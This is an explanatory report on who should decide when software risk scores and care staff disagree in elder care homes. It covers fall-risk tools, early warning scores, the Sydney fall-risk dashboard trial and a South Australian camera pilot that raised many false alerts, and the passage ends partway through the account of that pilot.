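# Who decides when an AI risk score and care staff disagree in residential elder care

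## Risk scores, alerts and staffing forecasts in a care home, and who acts on them

Residential elder care covers nursing homes, which provide nursing care, and assisted living, which provides housing and personal care, often with few or no nurses and under different law. Some homes now run software that estimates which residents are likely to fall, warns staff that a resident may be becoming ill, or works out how many staff a shift needs. *What kind of intelligence belongs in aged care?* (Barratt, 2025) lists fall prediction and pain detection among the jobs AI already does in the sector. Software that gives health workers an assessment or recommendation about a particular resident is called a clinical decision support system. A staff member still has to decide what to do about its output, and sometimes thinks it is wrong.

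Dorothy Macdonald, who was 86, moved from hospital into an English nursing home in June 2025. She had dementia and was very frail, and the home's manager had the impression that she was at high risk of falling. Staff nevertheless recorded her likelihood of falling as 2 out of 5, "low", and repeated that score after she had fallen in the home and tried to walk alone without her trolley. On the night of 11 August she fell in her bedroom, unseen, and broke her hip. She died eleven days later. The coroner, Lewis (2025), in *Dorothy Macdonald*, recorded the manager's admission that the repeated score was "always wrong", and judged the later score of 3 wrong as well. Lewis also thought the error had probably made no difference to the precautions the home took. The coroner's report doesn't mention any software, and staff produced the score themselves. But the manager's judgement and the written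 score disagreed, and apparently nobody had the job of settling which was right.

### What goes in and what comes out

A risk score is a number or category estimating how likely an event is for one resident over a stated period. For falls, the usual inputs are previous falls, medicines, illnesses, memory, strength and walking, and the resident's surroundings. Staff typically fill in a checklist on admission, every three to six months after that, and after a fall or a visible decline. Seaman, Ludlow and colleagues (2022) point out in *The use of predictive fall models for older adults receiving aged care* that a resident's risk can change from one day to the next, while the score on file may be months old.

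Software can recalculate risk scores far more often. The hospital study *Clinical Impact of an Analytic Tool for Predicting the Fall Risk* describes a tool that gave nurses a new prediction for every patient each morning, based on the previous 24 hours of data. If a reading was missing, the tool used the previous day's value or, if that was also missing, an average or the most common value, so a new score could be based partly on old data. Nurses could override the prediction on clinical judgement, for instance after a seizure or a new high-risk drug.

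How a score is built is separate from how often it is refreshed. In a fixed rule, experts decide in advance how many points each fact is worth, and anyone with the scoring sheet can redo the sum. It is still a fixed rule if a tablet computer adds up the points. A learned model takes its weights from past records and may use many more facts than a person could add up; one model in Seaman and colleagues' review used over 130. Wells and Park (2026) make the same distinction in *AI Comes for Nursing* and leave the older points-based scores out of their inventory of hospital AI.

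Risk models that learn from data can still be inaccurate. When Seaman and colleagues searched the literature in July 2020, they found only four fall models for aged care that used routine electronic records, and none of the four studies had put its model into practice. Two of the studies, both in home care, reported how well their models ranked people by risk, with results from 0.55 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That search is now old, but the 2025 review *Fall Risk Assessment and Prevention Strategies in Nursing Homes* still found traditional checklists in wide use because they are simple.

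An alert is a message sent to staff when a score or sensor reading crosses a set level, called the threshold. Many British homes watch for acute illness with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a fixed rule that doctors designed for hospitals. Staff measure temperature, pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and level of consciousness. The total score indicates a response, from repeating the measurements within a set time to calling for emergency help. Stocker, Russell and colleagues (2021), in *Experiences of a National Early Warning Score (NEWS) intervention in care homes*, stress that the score is meant to support a clinical decision, not replace one. It is only as recent as the last set of measurements, and in the area they studied some homes took baseline readings several times a week and others only sporadically. Barker, Eastaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Which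 acute deterioration tools are used in long-term care facilities*, reviewed 26 studies and found no robust evidence that NEWS or its alternatives help residents, although staff often felt more confident using them.

A staffing forecast is a computed estimate of the staff or care hours a home or shift needs. It is usually based on the number of residents and some measure of their needs, and a home recalculates it when either changes or before each rota. The crudest version is a flat ratio. A 2024 US rule would have required 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, which for 100 residents comes to 348 hours, or 43.5 eight-hour shifts, regardless of how ill the residents were. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates nursing homes, withdrew the ratio after Congress had blocked its enforcement until 2034. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards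 for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) objects, among other things, that a single number for every home ignores local labour supply and how sick the residents are. Homes must still have "sufficient" staff for residents' assessed needs, a standard that allows them to use a formula but leaves its results open to dispute.

Staffing forecasts are also harder to check than fall scores. Staff can compare a fall score with whether the resident fell, but an understaffed shift leads to late meals and unanswered bells throughout the building, and no single event shows that the forecast was wrong.

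### Who is in the building

By day, a large nursing home may have a manager, one or more registered nurses and a team of care assistants, with a doctor or community nurse visiting. At night there may be only care assistants and a single nurse. Since February 2026, US federal rules have again required a registered nurse for only eight consecutive hours each day. A licensed nurse must take charge of every shift, but that can be a practical nurse, who has a shorter training. So unless state law requires more, a US nursing home can go sixteen hours a day without a registered nurse on the premises. In some circumstances, a state can also waive the requirement to have a licensed nurse around the clock.

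Other homes can have less nursing cover. British residential homes, as distinct from nursing homes, have no registered nurse on site, and four of the seven managers Stocker and colleagues interviewed had no nursing background. The review *Recognising and responding to acute deterioration in care home residents* includes a study of two Australian homes, one with a registered nurse for 30 residents and the other with a registered nurse for 75. The nurses there relied on care assistants and less qualified nurses to bring concerns to them, which was probably unavoidable in the home with 75 residents per nurse.

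Each person's legal authority varies by country and by US state, but the outline is fairly stable. A care assistant (a "nurse aide" in US law) observes, helps, takes measurements where trained to, and reports. An assistant can always give a worried resident more attention, but cannot change a treatment. A registered nurse assesses the resident, plans care and decides whether to call a doctor. The doctor orders treatment, mostly from a distance. CMS (2020) requires a visit at least every 30 days for the first 90 days after admission and every 60 days after that, with the resident's whole programme of care reviewed at each visit. Between visits, staff have to consult the doctor by telephone. The federal *State Operations Manual* (2017) requires a home to arrange emergency physician cover 24 hours a day.

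Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more training or authority within a set time, and US nursing homes have a legal duty to do it. Under *Tag F580* (2017), a section of federal guidance for inspectors, a home must consult the resident's physician immediately about a significant deterioration. This duty depends on the resident's condition, whether or not an alert has gone off. In the HHS Departmental Appeals Board case *Oceanview Healthcare & Rehabilitation Center v. Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2016), the home contested $6,000 in penalties that CMS had imposed on it for failing to consult the physician immediately and to provide necessary care.

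Managers control the rota, referrals and day-to-day equipment. In a chain, head office usually sets the budget for these and buys the software, so people who have never met the resident may have decided much of what happens to her.

### Four decisions that often pass for one

Four decisions matter when a nurse and a risk score disagree. People who ask who should decide usually mean the nurse's decision at the bedside. The other three are where to set the score's threshold, how many staff will be there to respond, and whether the tool works, which someone should be checking.

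A lower threshold catches more of the residents who will fall but also flags more who will not. Homes can easily adopt a tool's existing threshold without choosing it themselves. Lee, Appiah-Kubi and colleagues (2023), in *Current Cut Points of Three Falls Risk Assessment Tools Are Inferior*, compared three fall tools on geriatric wards in Melbourne and found that the thresholds in use did worse than recalculated ones. A nurse cannot correct a poorly set threshold by disputing individual flags.

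The bedside decision is how to respond to a single output, and it can go wrong even when everybody accepts the score. PSNet's *Failure to Ensure Patient Safety Leads to Patient Falls in Nursing Homes* (2023), published on a US government patient-safety site, describes an 88-year-old woman with dementia who was known to be at high risk of falling. The home left her out of its fall-prevention programme because she could not walk. She fell while trying to get out of bed, broke her hip, and died soon after surgery. The commentary on the case points out that a confused person who cannot walk may still try to. The English coroner's report *Christiana Dawson* describes another home, where staff reviewed the resident's risk assessment and care plan after every fall but made no changes.

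Then there are the means to respond. *Julia Murphy*, also a coroner's report, concerns a woman who died after her 21st fall in a care home. The coroner found that nobody had formally sought funding for one-to-one supervision. In *Patricia Heaviside* a coroner heard that the person believed to own the home had been reluctant, even after the death, to pay for adequate falls equipment. No care assistant can decide either of those things, however good the score. The best trial result here also points to the response more than to the number: ARC East Midlands' *Reducing falls in care homes* reports 43% fewer falls from a programme that joined a risk checklist to practical guidance and staff training. (The trial tested the whole package, so nobody can say how much of the 43% the checklist earned.)

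Reviewing the tool means comparing its flags with what happened afterwards, and repeating the comparison as residents and care change. *The effectiveness of a multidisciplinary QI activity for accidental fall prevention* describes a hospital that re-analysed its fall tool every year. The tool scored 0.84 one year and 0.79 the next on the 0.5-to-1 scale. Successful prevention can distort this comparison, a problem the trial protocol *Predicting the risk of falling* calls the treatment paradox. If staff respond to a flag and prevent the fall, the data show a flagged resident who did not fall, which looks like a false alarm. A home that responds well will therefore make its tool look worse than it is, and withholding precautions to get a cleaner measurement would be unethical.

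### Overrides, and decisions without an owner

An override is a deliberate decision to go against a system's output. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a clear example from a Nevada hospital. An AI system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid and it might end up in her lungs. He warned the charge nurse, who told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument prescribed a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead.

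An upward override gives more care or caution than the output indicates, and a downward override gives less. Hart's refusal shows that the direction can be debatable, since he withheld a treatment out of caution. Most cases in a care home are plainer. Keeping a sensor mat beside a "low risk" resident is upward; leaving a "high risk" resident out of the falls programme is downward. Upward overrides are probably common, and care staff do not think of them as defiance. A home manager told Hodgson, Greaves and colleagues (2021), in *A study to introduce National Early Warning Scores (NEWS) in care homes*, that with residents they know, "if you're going with your gut, you go with your gut". (Legislators may define override more narrowly, as California's 2026 bills show.)

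If nobody saw an alert or had time to answer it, that is a non-response. Counting it as an override implies that staff made a judgement when they didn't, and it hides short staffing and alert fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly after many false alerts. The opposite failure is automation bias, in which people follow the computer's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, so there is no override to count.

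A nurse's judgement and a fall-risk score can rest partly on the same information. Nurses in the Swiss survey *Nurses' Clinical Practice in Nursing Homes* assessed fall risk from the resident's history of falls and from watching the resident walk. Most fall scores also include history of falls, so the nurse's assessment may match the score because both use the same fact, and the nurse adds only the information that the form does not record.

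The decision owner is the named role that must decide what to do about an output, has the authority and means to do it, and answers for it. At Dorothy Macdonald's nursing home, any nurse, the deputy manager or the manager could complete the risk assessment, but that did not make any one of them responsible for getting it right. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a nurse at UC Davis, a Californian hospital, who doubted a sepsis alert told a newspaper, "I just have to do it", while the hospital maintained that its protocols were recommendations and that nurses should use their judgement and contact the physician. If both statements were sincere, the nurse had an authority she did not know about or did not believe in. In a composite portrait that Wells and Park built from real nurses' experiences, a hospital nurse spends a week looking for anyone able to override the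 AI system that sets the rota, and finds nobody.

### The same accuracy in two different jobs

How much weight a flag deserves depends on how common the event is. Suppose a home has 100 residents, 40 of whom will fall in the next six months. This is realistic, since the PSNet commentary reports that over half of nursing home residents fall each year. Suppose also that the tool has a sensitivity of 75%, meaning that it flags 75% of the residents who go on to fall, and a specificity of 70%, meaning that it leaves 70% of those who don't fall unflagged. These numbers are ordinary. *Risk stratification for early and late falls in acute care settings* cites 71.8% and 77.2% for a Japanese hospital tool that earlier researchers had judged accurate enough.

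The tool flags 30 of the 40 who will fall, and 18 of the 60 who will not. So it flags 48 people, and 30 of the 48 fall. That share, 62.5%, is the positive predictive value. In general, with *p* for the proportion of residents who have the event:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

A hypothetical tool for acute illness has the same sensitivity and specificity and is used in a home where one resident in 100 starts to become ill on a given day.

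| Per 100 residents | Falls over six months | Acute illness starting today |
|---|---|---|
| Have the event | 40 | 1 |
| Flagged and have it | 30 | 0.75 |
| Flagged and do not | 18 | 29.7 |
| Share of flags that are right | 62.5% | about 2.5% |
| Have it but not flagged | 10 of 52 | 0.25 of about 70 |

The second tool is no worse than the first, but it has 99 well residents it could wrongly flag instead of 60. For 62.5% of its illness flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, its specificity would have to rise from 70% to about 99.5%.

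An illness rate of one in 100 residents a day may be too high. In the four English homes that Hodgson and colleagues studied, staff took 356 extra sets of readings over eight months because of falls, vomiting or general unwellness among 276 residents, or about one a day for every 200 residents. This is only a rough guide to the illness rate, because one illness may prompt several sets of readings and staff will have missed some illnesses. If one in 200 residents fell ill each day, only about 1.2% of the flags would be right.

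Suppose the home now adopts a single rule that staff must act on every flag unless a nurse records a reason not to. This is workable for falls, because there are only 48 residents to consider over six months. Most of the flags are right, so a nurse who wants to remove precautions from a flagged resident should have a reason specific to that resident. For acute illness, the same rule produces 30 flags a day, or about 900 a month. Of those 900, 22 or 23 are right. If each flag takes ten minutes to check and write up, staff spend five hours a day on them, in a home that may have a registered nurse on duty for eight hours a day.

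The opposite rule, that staff may dismiss any flag on their own judgement, is no better. Dismissing an illness flag will be right about 39 times in 40, but the fortieth resident may need a doctor that afternoon. An illness flag calls for a quick look at the resident and a comparison with how she usually is. Staff will normally find nothing wrong, and that hardly counts as an override. A fall flag calls for a change in the care plan that lasts for months, so declining to make it is a real decision.

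Ten of the 52 residents whom the fall tool does not flag, nearly one in five, will fall anyway, so a low score is a poor reason to remove a precaution that staff think necessary. The illness tool misses one sick resident in four, and in those cases the only warning may come from a care assistant who thinks the resident is not herself.

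## A fall-risk dashboard in Sydney care homes

Anglicare, a not-for-profit provider, runs 24 care homes in Sydney. Researchers at Macquarie University have worked with it on software that gives every resident a fall-risk score each day, with advice beside it. Staff at the homes already worked out a fall score from a checklist, but the checklist performed badly, which is the first argument for the new software.

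### The checklist

The Peninsula Health Falls Risk Assessment Tool, a fixed scoring rule dating from 1999, is among the most widely used fall checklists in Australian care homes. Staff spend two or three minutes awarding points for recent falls, medicines, psychological state and cognition. Totals run from 5 to 20, and anyone above 14 is considered likely to fall. Wabe, Siette and colleagues (2022) compared the first scores of 5,888 residents in 25 homes with the falls that staff reported over the next six months in *The use and predictive performance of the Peninsula Health Falls Risk Assessment*.

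In that time, 2,409 of the residents (41%) fell. The checklist had flagged 627 of them, a sensitivity of 26.0%. Its specificity was much higher, at 88.8%, but a tool can have high specificity simply because it flags very few people. The researchers also tried a lower threshold.

| | Flag above 14 (usual) | Flag above 10 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Residents flagged | 1,015 | 3,185 |
| Flagged and fell | 627 | 1,626 |
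| Fell without a flag | 1,782 | 783 |
| Sensitivity | 26.0% | 67.5% |
| Specificity | 88.8% | 55.2% |
| Share of flagged residents who fell | 61.8% | 51.1% |
| Share of unflagged residents who fell | 36.6% | 29.0% |

At the usual threshold, 62% of residents flagged as high risk fell, compared with 41% of all residents. A low score was almost uninformative, since 37% of residents who had one also fell. A home that tells staff to take precautions only with flagged residents will therefore miss about three-quarters of those who are going to fall, even if staff always follow the instruction.

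Some flagged residents may not have fallen because staff took precautions (the treatment paradox again). But even if all 388 flagged residents who did not fall would otherwise have fallen, the checklist's sensitivity would rise only to 36%.

Wabe and colleagues recommend the lower threshold, which homes can adopt without changing anything else. It identifies two-thirds of the people who fall, but it flags 54% of all residents, and nearly half of those flags are wrong. A home that can take precautions with that many residents might reasonably question whether it needs to score them.

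The checklist had performed better in its developers' own test, with a reported sensitivity of 58.4%, but that test covered only 291 patients at a single site, and only a fifth of them came from nursing homes. Staff also already know much of what the checklist measures, such as whether a resident has fallen in the past three months, which alone adds 8 points. Barker, Nitz and colleagues (2009), whose work Wabe and colleagues discuss, tested this checklist and three others on 87 residents, and none of the four did better than asking whether the resident had fallen in the past 12 months.

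### From 116 variables to four stages

The replacement is built around a learned model and also uses fixed rules. *Development of a Predictive Dashboard With Prescriptive Decision Support for Falls Prevention* (Silva, Wabe et al., 2025) describes the software, and *Development and internal validation of a dynamic fall risk prediction and monitoring* (Wabe, Meulenbroeks et al., 2024) describes the model.

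The dashboard draws on four sets of records that the homes already keep: residents' profiles, the medicines staff give each day, incident reports, and checklists from the Peninsula tool, the dashboard's predecessor. The researchers screened 116 variables from these records. They divided the stays of 5,492 permanent residents into months and used a method called landmarking to work out how well the information on file at the start of each month predicted a fall during that month. They fitted the model on 70% of the residents and tested it on the other 30%.

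They built separate models for residents with and without dementia, because the two groups fall at different rates and for partly different reasons. Between 14% and 21% of the residents with dementia in the first group fell in any given month, compared with 9% to 17% of those without it. Age raised the risk only for people without dementia. The final models have 15 predictors for residents with dementia and 12 for those without.

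The researchers then turned the weights into points that a nurse could add up by hand. For example, a woman with dementia who has trouble walking starts with 3 points. If she falls, she gets another 16 for the next six months. A new sleeping tablet adds 4, which drops to 1 once she has been taking it for a while. A course of antibiotics, which the model treats as a sign of infection, adds 4 more. She now has 27 of a possible 57 points, 16 of them from the fall.

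The model sorts residents into four stages, divided at the 16th, 50th and 84th centiles of the scores in the researchers' data, so stage 4 is roughly the top sixth. Wabe and colleagues avoided the words low, medium and high because they regard everybody in a care home as at high risk. That was sensible, but boundaries set by rank don't reflect how many residents a home has the staff to help.

The score on the dashboard updates every 24 hours. The advice beside it comes from fixed rules that combine the resident's current risk, mobility problems, drugs known to increase falls, and the places where the resident usually falls. Staff also see the precautions they chose at the last checklist.

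### How accurate it is, and what it leaves out

The model mostly scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on the 0.5-to-1 scale, while the checklist scored 0.57. The model is probably better, but the comparison favors it. The checklist's score covers six months and is based on each resident's first checklist, which staff often filled in when they had only just met the person. The model predicts one month ahead and usually has a record of the resident's recent falls in the home. It would be fairer to compare the model with the single question about past falls.

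Even with better ranking, the model still raises many false flags. Suppose 17% of residents with dementia fall in a month, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 66%, both typical of the test results. By the formula in the previous section, about a third of the residents it flags will fall that month.

The test residents also came from the same provider as the other residents. Wabe and colleagues say the model needs testing elsewhere, and the record of earlier fall models is good reason to insist on it. Seaman and colleagues reviewed four such models for aged care and found that researchers had tested only one on outside data. The Peninsula checklist's sensitivity fell by more than half when it was tested outside the setting where it was developed.

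The daily update does not refresh every input. Diagnoses, including dementia, come from the admission record, so a resident who develops dementia later may still be scored by the wrong model. Mobility and psychological state come from the latest checklist, however old it is. Silva and colleagues illustrate the dashboard with resident 8010, a man with dementia, delirium and a past stroke, on 31 December 2021, when his most recent checklist was from April.

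The same man had fallen four times in the previous six months, mostly in the afternoon and in or near his bedroom. The model put him in stage 3. For fall history, it uses only whether a resident has fallen in the past six months, so four falls add the same 16 points as one. The advice was to monitor him regularly, check his bedroom and bathroom for hazards, and review his drugs. An experienced nurse would probably have thought of all that, but the dashboard saves her from searching four separate systems to find the pattern.

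### What managers and carers see

One view shows managers the falls, injuries and hospital transfers across all the homes, with a chart that highlights homes with unusually high rates. A second view lists one home's residents by stage, with any change since the day before. The plan was to email this view to users daily. Carers and nurses can open a page on each resident and another on that resident's medicines.

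Managers need more than the stages, which would have made one home in their example, "Facility F", look fairly safe. It had 17.55 falls per 1,000 resident-days in 2021, about twice the provider's average of 8.36. Yet at the end of that year the model put only 22% of its residents in the top two stages, where about half would be normal. Either the model underestimates risk there, or the cause is something it has no data on, such as the building, since the records contained nothing usable on floors or other surroundings. The researchers altered some details to hide the home's identity, so this is a hint at most.

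### What nurses and doctors asked for

Dodds, Meulenbroeks and colleagues (2025), in *Simple but complex*, interviewed three general practitioners (GPs) and then showed prototypes to 20 people: 12 care home staff, four GPs and four geriatricians. The 20 wanted to see the resident's current mobility and medicines, which the first version left out. They also wanted the dashboard to highlight the risks that somebody could change and show what to do about them. They strongly disliked pop-up alerts and preferred a summary page or a change of colour, although one staff member wanted to be told about any fall in the past 24 hours.

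Doctors in particular distrusted the data, and said they would probably disregard the dashboard if they couldn't tell where its information came from. They had reason for this distrust, as GPs described paper drug charts, the same notes typed into two systems, and medication reviews that took three or four weeks to come back.

Geriatricians saw problems with showing the risk as a percentage. One did not want staff calling for a review because a resident's risk had gone from 58% to 65% overnight. Another said that a nurse who saw a score of 91% "would be paranoid that Mrs Smith is about to fall today", and might make her sit down and do nothing all day. A third pointed out that the chart did not make clear that it showed the risk for the next month. If the risk is spread evenly, a 91% chance of falling within a month is about an 8% chance on any one day. The later design shows the resident's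 current risk category as a stage from 1 to 4, in words and colours.

Staff also disagreed about who would use the dashboard. In one workshop, a participant expected nurses, care coordinators and the care manager to monitor it. Another thought they would encourage care staff to look at it, "but they probably won't".

### The trial

The researchers plan to compare ten homes that have the dashboard with ten that do not, chosen at random from Anglicare's 24. ANZCTR's *Implementation and evaluation of a dashboard of predictive analytics and decision support* (2022), the trial's entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry, gives a planned start in early 2023, but it began on 11 November 2024. After a month for staff to get used to the dashboard, the researchers count falls per 1,000 resident-days over 12 months. They expected to finish collecting data in March 2026, and no results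 appear to have been published yet.

A second entry, ANZCTR's *Implementation and evaluation of a dashboard of predictive analytics and decision support* (2025), seems to describe the same trial. The researchers registered this entry after the trial had started. The two entries differ on at least one important point: the first lists the allocation of homes as concealed, and the second lists it as not concealed.

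The trial's result will need careful interpretation. Staff know whether their home has the dashboard, and they also write the incident reports that the researchers use to count falls. A home that is paying more attention to falls may report more of them. The model was also trained on this provider's own records, so the trial tests it where it should perform best. Because the comparison is with usual care, any reduction in falls could be due to the score, the advice, the emails or the extra attention.

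The secondary outcomes include injuries, quality of life and attendance at leisure activities. None of them measures whether staff followed the dashboard's recommendations. The researchers do log which users open the dashboard, which would help to distinguish staff who decided against its advice from those who never saw it.

### Does a score add anything if everyone needs a full assessment?

In England, by contrast, the guideline body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), advises against using prediction tools to work out a person's risk of falling. This is the first recommendation in its *Falls* (2025), according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs. HCPA's *Assessing for Falls Risk* (2025), a summary for care providers, takes this to rule out any tool that assigns a number or a hierarchy of risk. It tells homes to carry out a full assessment covering many causes of falls,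 and to avoid blanket measures. On that reading, using the Sydney stages in an English home would go against NICE's guidance.

For people living in the community, NICE bases the offer of a full assessment on facts such as a fall in the past year in someone living with frailty. Many care home residents would meet that test, with no need to calculate a risk score. International guidelines recommend a full assessment for every resident on admission and every year after that, but Wabe and colleagues doubt that understaffed homes can do this.

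The best argument for prediction is that learned models have improved on the old rules. *The Potential of AI in Nursing Care* (2025), a study of two German hospitals, is the largest recent test. In a university hospital with 931,726 patients, the learned model scored 0.926, while two sets of rules based on published guidelines scored 0.703 and 0.565. In a geriatric hospital with 12,773 patients, the model scored only 0.735, and the rules scored 0.556 and 0.606.

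Neither hospital is a care home, but the geriatric hospital is much more like one. The university hospital treated adults of all ages, and only 1.1% of them fell, so a model could do well there largely by distinguishing young, mobile patients from old, frail ones. That doesn't help where nearly everyone is old and frail. The comparison may also have been unfair to the rules, because the researchers reconstructed them from hospital data and dropped any rule for which the data were missing. Sharing what the models had learned by training across both hospitals at once didn't help either, and lowered the university hospital's score to 0.841. A care home buying a model with an impressive accuracy figure should ask what kind of patients the figure is based on.

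An accurate risk score is useful only if it leads to action that prevents falls. *Interventions for preventing falls in older people in care facilities* (Dyer, Kwok and colleagues, 2025), a Cochrane systematic review, covered 104 trials with 68,964 participants. Overall, programmes that combined several measures according to each resident's risks had no clear effect on the rate of falls. In seven trials where the home's own staff were engaged and tailored the programme to residents' circumstances, the rate fell by 39%. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the reviewers used the same trials to identify the features that made programmes successful. Exercise alone cut falls by about 32%, but the benefit disappeared once the exercise stopped.

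The reviewers found little or no difference from reviewing medicines alone. But a medication review is one of the dashboard's standard pieces of advice, and medicines account for nearly half of the possible points in its dementia model. Medicines may predict falls partly because ill people take more of them. ANZCTR's second entry also gives clearing trip hazards from the floor and extra supervision as examples of the advice. Exercise isn't among the examples, though the full set of rules may include it.

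Action Falls, the British programme with the 43% reduction, did not use a prediction model. In *Effectiveness of clinical decision support in fall prevention among older adults*, Solli, Olsen and colleagues (2026) report that the trial covered 1,657 residents, with an average age of 85, and 3,609 care home staff. Staff used a paper checklist of risk factors and what to do about each. They could go straight from a resident's particular problems to the remedies, without first deciding whether the resident was "high risk". Dyer and colleagues put the cost at £20,889 per year of life in good health, based on a single trial that is evidently this one, since it is the same size.

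Solli and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and found that decision support probably reduces the rate of falls in hospitals and residential care by about a quarter. They classed only one, a 2005 American nursing home study, as automatic risk prediction followed by advice. The evidence is therefore mostly for checklists that lead to action, and very little of it covers predictions like Anglicare's.

Every care home resident should get a full assessment, so staff should not use the Sydney score to choose who gets one. It might help them choose whom to reassess each week. A daily score can pick up a new sedative or an infection months before the next routine checklist, and producing it takes no staff time. But a home could get much of this benefit from a short list of triggers for reassessment: a fall, a new sedative or an infection. The Sydney trial can't show whether the model works better than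 such a list, because no home in the trial is using one.

### When a high-risk resident wants to keep walking

A fall score doesn't measure how much a resident would mind falling or giving up her walk to the dining room. She could accept that her risk is 91% and still prefer to walk. Recording her choice as an override of the prediction would then be misleading, because she doesn't dispute it.

NICE begins its falls guideline with people's right to be involved in discussions and make informed decisions about their care. If a resident understands the danger and can weigh it, she decides whether to walk, and the home's job is to make the walk safer. Staff can clear the route, find better shoes, offer hip protectors or arrange for someone to walk with her at the time of day when she usually falls. They can also tell her plainly what worries them. Staff should listen to a daughter who would rather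 her mother stayed in the chair, but the decision is not the daughter's.

Dementia makes this harder, and more than half the residents in the Sydney model's data had it. A diagnosis doesn't mean a resident can't decide for herself. She may be unable to manage her money but still understand that she could fall and break a hip. If she can't weigh the risk, somebody else has to decide for her, and the law on who that is differs from place to place. That person still has to consider what she wants and what she would lose, which a stage 4 label doesn't show.

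The geriatrician worries that the score could harm Mrs Smith even if everyone means well. A nurse sees a high score, fears being blamed for a fall, and keeps Mrs Smith in a chair. Mrs Smith doesn't fall that day, so this looks like good care, and the next shift does the same. After some weeks she is weaker and less steady. Her trouble with walking then adds 3 points to her score, which seems to confirm that the nurse was right.

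No source here measures how often this happens. The exercise trials do suggest that inactivity harms residents, since they lost the protection soon after they stopped exercising. The precautions can also confine people. Participants in the workshops that Dodds and colleagues ran wanted guidance on bed rails, hip protectors and crash mats. A resident can walk around wearing a hip protector, but a bed rail may stop her getting up at all, and it is a restraint if that is its purpose.

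The trial's main outcome, falls per 1,000 resident-days, could improve because residents moved less. Quality of life and leisure attendance give some indication of whether this happened, but a direct measure of walking would be better. The wider literature is not much help. Dyer and colleagues found that trials reported unwanted effects poorly and that the evidence on them was of very low certainty.

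### Who owns the response to a fall score

Silva and colleagues specify who can see each page of the dashboard, but not who must act when a resident moves from stage 2 to stage 3. If nurses, coordinators and the care manager all monitor the dashboard, each can reasonably assume that another has dealt with the change.

Responsibility for responding to the score naturally falls to the registered nurse in charge of the resident's care plan, or to the manager in a home without nurses. That person can look at the resident, talk to her and the care assistants, and change the plan. The GP still decides on medicines, the facility manager decides on extra supervision or equipment, and the provider chooses where the stages begin and what each should trigger. Care assistants should not have to be responsible for the response, but they need a way to tell the nurse that the score looks wrong.

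Giving more care than the score indicates should need very little justification. A care assistant's remark that a resident seems unsteady is enough reason for a closer look. The Peninsula figures show that a low score offers little reassurance, and the newer model does not account for some things that staff can see, such as a slippery floor or whether a resident has fallen once or four times. The exception is extra caution that restricts the resident. Keeping her in a chair or behind a bed rail needs a stronger reason than a score can provide, whether it is high or low.

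A nurse who gives less than the score indicates needs a reason specific to that resident. The data may be out of date or misleading; for example, a resident who takes antibiotics to prevent infections still gets the points for having one. Staff may have already tried the precaution and found that it upset the resident or made no difference, or the resident may have refused it. It is not enough that the resident will probably get through the month without falling, because that is true of about two in three flagged residents.

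If the nurse agrees with the score but has nobody to send, the manager who controls the rota decides what to do next.

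## The South Australian camera pilot and its 12,000 false alerts

From March 2021 to March 2022, two South Australian care homes tested cameras and microphones linked to software that detected possible falls and cries for help. The system raised more than 12,000 alerts that nobody verified as real events. In the last few months, staff could no longer respond to every alert, and they missed at least one for a resident who had fallen.

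SA Health, the state health department, operated both homes and ran the pilot. Northgate House is a specialist mental health service, and Mount Pleasant is the aged care service of a district hospital. The department hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to evaluate the results. According to InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial* (2022), the trial followed a case in which a resident's daughter hid a camera in an Adelaide nursing home and exposed abuse by a carer, so falls were not the original reason for the cameras.

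### From detection to telephone call

The software was a machine-learning model that was meant to improve with experience of the two homes. It looked for falls, "assist" events, calls for help and screams, according to PwC's evaluation as reported in iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. The "assist" alert was originally labelled "violence", which made staff feel accused of abuse when it went off by mistake. PwC recorded concern from the outset that the programmed events did not match how residents usually moved. Residents who were often on their feet or often loud set off more alerts, which made a mental health service a hard place to start.

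The common areas and bedrooms had cameras and microphones, but the bedroom devices ran only with consent. InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* reports that 41 of 57 residents or their guardians consented. They could withdraw at any time. Dementia Australia's *Review into technology and closed-circuit television in aged care* (2022) explains that the right to withdraw may not protect everyone, because a resident with dementia may forget having agreed, and a form signed on admission may not suit someone who later needs to be washed and changed in her bedroom.

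When the software detected an event, it texted an off-site monitoring centre, and an operator there phoned the home. The system saved a recording of each event, from 90 seconds before it to five minutes after. But the operators didn't see any footage, Alalouff reported for the trade site IFSEC Insider. They couldn't tell a fallen resident from a kneeling nurse, so they could only pass the message on, and someone in the home had to check.

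The planning seems to have focused on how fast the message would arrive. In South Australian Hansard (2019), the record of the state parliament, a member asked why the tender allowed a slower response than an earlier supplier had offered. The health minister, Stephen Wade, declined to discuss the tender. Wade described the alert chain to parliament the following year, in South Australian Hansard's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2020). His account ended with the centre notifying the home and did not cover what would happen if nobody there was free.

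### Four months of calibration, then a new trigger

The system went live at Mount Pleasant on 22 March 2021 and at Northgate a week later. By 30 March, Wade had told parliament that someone flicking a bin liner had triggered the sensors (South Australian Hansard, 2021). The pilot included a four-month commissioning phase to calibrate the system. Adjustments during the year included turning down the microphones, adding cameras to cover blind spots and patching the software so that it could distinguish a person from a coat on a chair. The contractor also acted out movements on site to train the software.

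In October 2021 the pilot added a "sit fall" alert, which was supposed to reduce false alerts by recognising crouching. Care staff routinely drop to one knee to help a resident. The system detected that as a fall too, and false alerts spiked.

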